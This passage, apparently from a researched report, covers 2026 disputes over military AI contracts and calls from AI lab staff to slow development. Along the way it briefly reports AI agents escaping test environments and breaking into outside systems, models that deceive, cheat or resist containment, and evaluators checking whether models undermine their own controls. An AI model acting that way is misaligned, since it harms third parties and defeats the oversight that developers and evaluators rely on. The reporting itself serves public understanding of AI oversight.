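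Anthropic had much more leverage than any group of its engineers would have. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its Grok model was not considered a full replacement, so the Pentagon needed OpenAI or Google.

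### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", some employees of those two companies asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand".

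Their reasoning was sound. A company may be willing to refuse if its competitors do too, but unwilling to lose the contract and the government's goodwill while a competitor takes both. Refusing becomes much safer if each company knows that the others will also refuse. Campaigners had similarly asked every technology company to turn down Pentagon work in 2018, but far fewer companies could have replaced Claude than could have replaced Google on Maven. However, the letter showed only where some of the staff stood. The executives who would sign the contracts had made no promises to one another, and a formal pact between competitors not to sell might have broken competition law.

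By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March there were nearly 900. Google's parent company has almost 200,000 employees, so well under 1% of them signed, compared with about 5% of Google's staff for the Maven letter. The comparison is a little unfair because most of the parent company's employees do not build AI models.

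The signers only made a request, and they could stay anonymous. They did not threaten to leave, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to in 2023 to get Sam Altman back as chief executive.

The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on the company's Gemini model. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

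On 26 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, but that he would look for a deal of his own. Pentagon officials were insisting that OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

### OpenAI's contract before and after the outcry

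OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks failed. The next day it published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which said the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI employees publicly questioned the company's deal with the Pentagon, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's store, The Decoder reported. Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and on 2 March OpenAI announced additional clauses.

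| Subject | Text published on 28 February | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | Same |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency | Not excluded | Would need a new agreement |
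| Autonomous weapons | No independent control of them where law or policy requires a human | Same |

The clause on bought data was the most important change. The first version protected only "private information", which would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers "up for grabs", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put it. Amodei had described the purchase of such data when he refused to sign.

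The new wording still leaves room for argument, because it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst had the model search a huge set of purchased records for foreign agents, and it compiled profiles of thousands of Americans along the way, the analyst could say that nobody had intended to watch the Americans. The clause also begins "consistent with applicable laws", which government lawyers might read as a promise only to obey the law. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the update had addressed the original gap, but he said publicly, in remarks quoted by TechRadar, that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

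The weapons clause did not change. It applies only where law or policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by rewriting them. It also said that the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry its model on board. The cloud restriction does make such a weapon harder to build, since an enemy can jam a drone's connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon that stays connected.

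OpenAI also kept control of the software that checks requests for forbidden uses, and said that its security-cleared staff would help oversee the work. It could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. According to a Google researcher, Google's 2026 contract gave it no comparable power over how the military used its models. If OpenAI's protections work as described, they partly address the worry that a company loses all influence once it delivers its product.

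Outsiders cannot check whether they do. The contract amendment of 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", but that section is entirely blacked out in The Intercept's copy. The same amendment allows the Pentagon to station OpenAI engineers with combat commands.

Another document raised doubts about what the Pentagon wanted from those engineers. It described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", which would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract and then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said that the document was a draft and that it had rejected the phrase, so even on its account the Pentagon had asked for such models. The Pentagon said that no active contract with OpenAI contained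 the phrase.

The grade for OpenAI's contract is "changed terms", and its staff deserve part of the credit. Altman apologised to them first, calling the rushed deal "opportunistic and sloppy" in an internal post. But customers were also leaving, and outside critics were making the same complaints, so nobody can say how much the staff contributed. Anthropic also deserves some credit, because its refusal had made surveillance the main public issue. The Pentagon probably gave up little by agreeing to the new language. One official told Axios that it proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". OpenAI said in September that the limits were still in its contract.

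Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in protest. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and killing without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She was objecting partly to haste, which Altman had himself admitted. But the Pentagon was buying language models and she ran robotics, so her resignation did not affect OpenAI's ability to fulfil the contract, and there is no sign that it changed the terms.

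### The label and the lawsuits

At the end of February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the designation covered only the use of Claude in direct connection with Pentagon contracts and so did not affect most of Anthropic's customers.

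The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran that March, including to identify targets. This use did not cross either of Anthropic's red lines. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. Anthropic, which had fought to restrict two uses of Claude, apparently could not see how the military used it in the war.

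On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, one in federal court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, because the government had used two different laws against it. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a supporting brief. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. They signed as individuals, and their employers remained free to take the contracts Anthropic had lost.

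The San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, suspended the government's actions in late March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). The Pentagon's behaviour supported her findings, because it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, as she noted in a passage quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Government lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware.

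On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, by two to one, in a case concerning a 2018 supply-chain law. The majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It also found good reason to doubt Claude's reliability. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation then under way, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

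Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her point has force because Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, whereas a saboteur hides what the product will do. The majority would answer that a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whether or not the limits were disclosed. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier sides with the dissent and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had made clear which threats it meant.

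On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to do so. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, but it covered only one of the two designations, and the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

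This case is graded "one participant withdrew", although it would be more accurate to say that Anthropic was thrown out. Its refusal clearly caused the outcome. Anthropic has kept its red lines, but the Pentagon still gets AI from other companies.

The lawsuits show that the law treats a company that refuses differently from an employee who does. The First Amendment, on which Lin relied, stops the government from punishing a company for its opinions. It does not bind private employers, so an engineer fired by Google for making the same argument about surveillance could not sue on that ground. A company can also pay for years of litigation and make up some of its losses elsewhere, as Anthropic did when ChatGPT users switched to Claude.

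### Whether a company should have a veto

The Pentagon mainly argued that private companies should not overrule the lawful decisions of an elected government. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", according to Common Dreams. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the Secretary of Defense. Satya Nadella had made a similar argument in 2019, when he defended Microsoft's Army headsets against objections from his own employees.

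The argument starts with accountability, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. If every supplier could add its own rules, commanders would need to know a dozen companies' policies before using their equipment, and might find out during a battle that one of them objected. Defense officials told Axios they feared that Anthropic would raise questions at critical moments, which the company denied. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, shares part of the concern, telling The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations had the power to make decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations".

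One reply is that Anthropic vetoed only the use of its own product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose other contractors and offered to help it switch without disrupting operations. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. The reply is weaker for the weeks before that deal, when the Pentagon had no good substitute on its classified networks. But a shortage of substitutes is a reason for a company to give notice and help with the handover, as Anthropic offered to do, and doesn't oblige it to sell on whatever terms the buyer wants.

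A second reply is that a use can be lawful even if neither voters nor legislators ever approved it. Congress wrote most surveillance law before anyone could use AI to build a detailed profile of every American from purchased data. Government lawyers also decide what the law allows, often in secret. The Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should fill such gaps and that a company should not legislate through its contracts, and in the long run that is right. But Anthropic's refusal did not prevent Congress from legislating, including by openly authorising the practice.

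The third reply applies only to weapons. A manufacturer usually knows the limits of its product better than the buyer does, and few people would say that an engineer who declines to certify an unsafe aircraft usurps the government's authority. If the Pentagon tests the product and disagrees, it can buy from someone who will certify it.

The veto argument is therefore much stronger against a company that wants to keep control of its product during military operations than against one that refuses to sell. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept its own filters and staff in the system, so it may have more day-to-day influence over military use than a company that refuses to sell. The argument justifies the Pentagon choosing another supplier, but not punishing the first one for its opinions.

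The argument that refusal gives employees a veto has little force against individual staff. When Kalinowski left OpenAI, she didn't stop anyone else from doing the work. Employees would have something like a veto only if so many refused at once that the company could not deliver, which has not happened in any dispute over a military contract.

### Google's staff and the DeepMind resignation

Google gave the Pentagon access to its AI for classified work in April. In the same week, more than 600 employees asked the company to reject the deal, according to Daily AI Bites, a minor news site. If that number is right, the protest was much smaller than the one over Maven. Google ignored it. In 2025 the company had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, so the protesters could no longer accuse it of breaking its own rules. Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a court brief in support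 of Anthropic, but Google still accepted the work a few weeks later.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from several companies on its classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* names SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, along with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW listed only seven, without Oracle. The announcement used the phrase "lawful operational use", which is close to the wording Anthropic had rejected. Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one of the companies said its contract required human oversight in certain situations.

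The agreements took away most of the leverage Anthropic had held in February, because the Pentagon now had several suppliers for its classified networks and could much more easily replace the next company to refuse. "We Will Not Be Divided" had predicted how this would happen, and both of the companies it tried to keep together had signed.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract. She had joined in 2023 to work on AI that routes power through electricity grids more efficiently, and began to question her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. She stayed away on sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), Biddle contrasts her with other researchers who quit that autumn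 because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

In a letter, Liguori asked her colleagues to "stay human" and said she no longer believed that the technology would do more good than harm. She opposed Google's military contracts in general, while Anthropic's Amodei wanted to keep his company's and change two clauses.

Her months away from work put no pressure on the Pentagon, since she worked on electricity grids and few people outside the company can have noticed her absence. Her resignation letter and interviews with Biddle turned a private refusal into a public protest. Google kept the contract, and the grade for its staff's dissent is "no change".

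In 2025 about 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military customers. A union can organise people who would not dare to act alone and, unlike many letter-writing campaigns, can survive the departure of its most committed members. Liguori discussed unions with Biddle as one way for engineers to influence their companies.

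A union at DeepMind would face a legal problem similar to that of American protesters. British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, duties or dismissals, so a strike over military use of Gemini would probably not qualify. The union would have a stronger legal case if it demanded that employment contracts give every engineer the right to decline military work, because that dispute would be about duties. Such a clause would let engineers refuse the work without resigning, though Google could still sell to the Pentagon.

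## Calls from inside the labs to slow down, July–December 2026

The employees who protested about Pentagon contracts objected to particular customers and uses. In the second half of 2026, staff at the frontier labs made the broader complaint that their companies were improving AI faster than anyone could make it safe, and this time many of their bosses said they agreed.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to having AI systems do the work of AI researchers, including work on their own successors. The signers could not predict how much this would speed up progress, and they saw a real risk that AI would improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it.

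The 1,134 AI staff asked only that the US government back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling how fast automated AI development proceeds. Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, and were not asking anyone to do so yet. That would require some way to measure progress and to check that competitors and other countries were keeping to an agreed speed.

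The signers' reasoning resembled that of "We Will Not Be Divided", the February letter about military AI. They thought each company might be willing to slow down if the others did, but none wanted to do it alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government.

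The list had grown to 1,171 names by the next day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, put the total at more than 1,300 in September.

Most of this was probably not dissent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, as did four of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Stan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed it. Some of these signers could have slowed their own company's work immediately, but they addressed the government because they thought slowing down alone would only let competitors get ahead. Anthropic had used the same argument in February, when it dropped a promise to halt development if it could not control the risks.

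An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company. Signing was closer to dissent at Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came out against a coordinated slowdown in September, although its chief scientist had asked for the means to carry one out. Some signers went further than the shared text in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

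"Pacing the Frontier" did not commit its signers to stop any work, so they could go on automating AI research until a government acted. The physicists who boycotted Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars") funding had at least given up the chance of a grant.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Nolan dated the announcement to Monday, but *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) and *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) both date it to Tuesday, and *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the thread the same evening.

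Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic, he thought, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. This is the argument about less careful suppliers that came up over Project Maven, but here a company was using it to justify its own work.

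He called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take on everyone's behalf. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models. He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to quit.

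Coxon had not revealed any hidden misconduct, though Axios called him a whistleblower. He told the site that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He called Anthropic irresponsible for taking part in the race at all, a criticism that gave regulators nothing specific to investigate.

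He left Anthropic after four months and so gave up his first equity there, which employees receive after six. Nobody has published the value of those shares, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. He kept the equity he had earned at OpenAI.

The thread had more than 100 million views by the next morning. Paddo (2026) counted 169 million by 13 September in a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob*. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post got when he left OpenAI in 2024. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read the thread. Even so, no earlier resignation over AI had received nearly as much attention.

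Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made Coxon much harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger led the company's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their developers intend. Within hours, he replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought that the risk from current models was low and that Anthropic was trying its best. But he said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, and was not clearly on track to get one.

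Samuel Marks, who led another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Researchers had methods to "nudge" AI towards better behaviour, but no reliable way to align it.

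Coxon left the company, while Hubinger and Marks spoke out and stayed, and one person could not have done both at once. By leaving, Coxon had shown that he was willing to make a sacrifice for his opinion, but the company could have described him as a newcomer who didn't know its safety work. Hubinger and Marks ran parts of that work. They took a risk too, because they could have lost their jobs, though the chief executive soon said much the same as they had.

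### The executives respond

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He did not mean that they should stop training them, and he expected progress to still seem fast. Paddo quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared slowing down then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research.

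He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab would give a team of outside experts the kind of access that employees have. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models, as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
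2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

He thought the easiest global agreement would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites can't photograph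 a better training method the way they could photograph missile silos.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He said the labs did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he too distinguished pacing AI development from stopping it, saying that AI would still progress rapidly, but more slowly than it could, because safety checks take time and money.

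Elon Musk also said development needed to slow down. Even before Coxon resigned, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported having the ability to slow down, according to a comment that Google researcher Stephanie Chan attached to the July letter.

ABC News listed President Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with the profit motive and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China. But Trump was more willing to let outsiders inspect the labs. Anthropic and other companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

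### How much the resignation caused

Four days after Coxon resigned, the head of his company endorsed a slowdown and its main competitor promised to match part of the plan. Much of this was already under way when he resigned, so his resignation can't account for all of it.

Amodei took the title of his essay from the July letter, which he and more than a thousand others had signed six weeks earlier. During the summer, AI agents from several developers had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated. The morning after Coxon's announcement, The Straits Times quoted a blog post in which Pachocki called for "extreme caution".

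Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the most serious of the intrusions. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that were just as badly aligned might be able to take over the internet. He did not give Coxon as a reason. Although an executive has a motive to leave out a critical ex-employee, Amodei's reasons fit the order of events, and he is unlikely to have worked out a detailed plan for three levels of coordination in four days.

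The concession also differed from what Coxon wanted. He had called for agreements between companies and countries, and his thread did not mention evaluators. If Anthropic had been giving in to him, it would more likely have offered something he asked for.

The resignation probably affected the timing and publicity. Reporters asked every major lab where it stood, and it would have been awkward for Altman to refuse a safeguard his rival had just accepted. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to suspend AI development until a federal regulator existed, could now cite "the very people building this technology". Without Coxon, Amodei would probably still have published a plan that autumn, but fewer people would have noticed it and OpenAI might not have matched it so quickly.

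Coxon's departure put no visible pressure on Anthropic's research. He was one of many people doing pretraining and had just joined. His influence came from what he said about the work and from colleagues who confirmed it.

### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic was the first to act, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a financial interest in the technology selling.

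The more independent choice was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how risky they are. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

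OpenAI took longer, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company. They will investigate whether its models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed.

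Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised. The evaluators get access to material relevant to particular investigations, whereas an employee can look around and follow a suspicion. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an inspector's.

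OpenAI keeps a lot of control under its terms with Apollo. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo may say publicly when these limits have affected its conclusions. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or was not allowed to report what it found.

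Between the promise and the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate one of the summer's intrusions. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, urging the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

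OpenAI said on 9 October that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders cannot judge who was right. The three warned that their dismissal had already made colleagues more reluctant to speak freely about safety. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, other employees may now hesitate to answer METR's questions, and an evaluator inside a company relies on staff who are willing to explain what they know.

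### Training and releases continue

OpenAI told reporters on 8 September, a few hours before Coxon's thread, that it had begun training a new model on 28 August. It described this model as significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable one it had released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. According to its announcement, they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

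None of this directly contradicts what the executives had promised, since both had said that pacing did not mean stopping. But neither company had said how fast was too fast, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab that releases a new model every few months is holding back a great deal or not at all.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence about the speed of AI development. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

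METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative estimate that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other labs' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, so the models may not have improved as quickly at messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

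Most of the period that METR studied came before Amodei promised anything, so the acceleration does not prove that Anthropic broke its word. But it does mean that a real slowdown would have to be large. If Anthropic halved its current rate of improvement, it would only return to roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, which many people already considered alarming.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR had publicly raised a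 doubt that Anthropic's own report had not settled, which is what Amodei said outside evaluators were for.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

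The report gives no count of the people who held these views, and the employees had not published a joint demand. But if the report is accurate, the disagreement had moved from a hypothetical future system to existing models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

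Anthropic had a good point. A company that withholds a dangerous model from customers can still use it to write code, run experiments and design the next model. Withholding the model would make the public safer from misuse, but it would not stop the acceleration that the July signers feared, and fewer outsiders could see what the model was able to do.

### The charge of marketing

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. The suspicion was reasonable in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, because a technology that seems powerful enough to end the world could also seem worth $2 trillion. Amodei acknowledged that people also accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it seeks rules that would burden smaller competitors more than itself.

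Coxon answered the charge in his thread, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt". In his experience, executives and senior researchers toned down their private fears when speaking to the press. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, since he had left before receiving any equity. He could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's valuation, but he is unlikely to have been trying to raise it when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

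Hubinger's statement is also hard to explain as advertising. Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, but he said publicly that it had no plan for aligning what it was trying to build. Such fears also did not begin with people who had shares to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and a 10% chance when asked specifically about losing control of it.

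The charge is more plausible against the executives, who can believe in the danger and still benefit from talking about it. A company that only wanted publicity would probably warn loudly and give up little. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That looks like a sacrifice, but Nolan had reported a few days earlier that its timetable was already slipping towards 2027. Both companies let in evaluators who could embarrass them, but kept the power to redact. On this evidence, the executives were probably sincere about the risk but reluctant to give up much to reduce it unless their competitors did too.

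Sincere people can also be wrong about the odds. Hubinger's 10% was a personal judgement, and there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a probability. The staff's warnings are good evidence that people close to the work are frightened, but weaker evidence of how likely the disaster is.

### Proposals for a limit

At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A lab that wanted to go beyond a limit would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

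Pachocki suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it always gave the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In general, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave each correct word. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable.

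Perplexity is appealing partly because a lab can measure it during training, before anyone has used the model for anything dangerous. A week earlier, OpenAI had published a record of how its models had improved at prediction. To share a limit, however, the labs would all have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data so that no model could memorise it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at planning, coding or using a computer without making it better at predicting text. A lab at its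 perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its model in these ways without breaching the limit.

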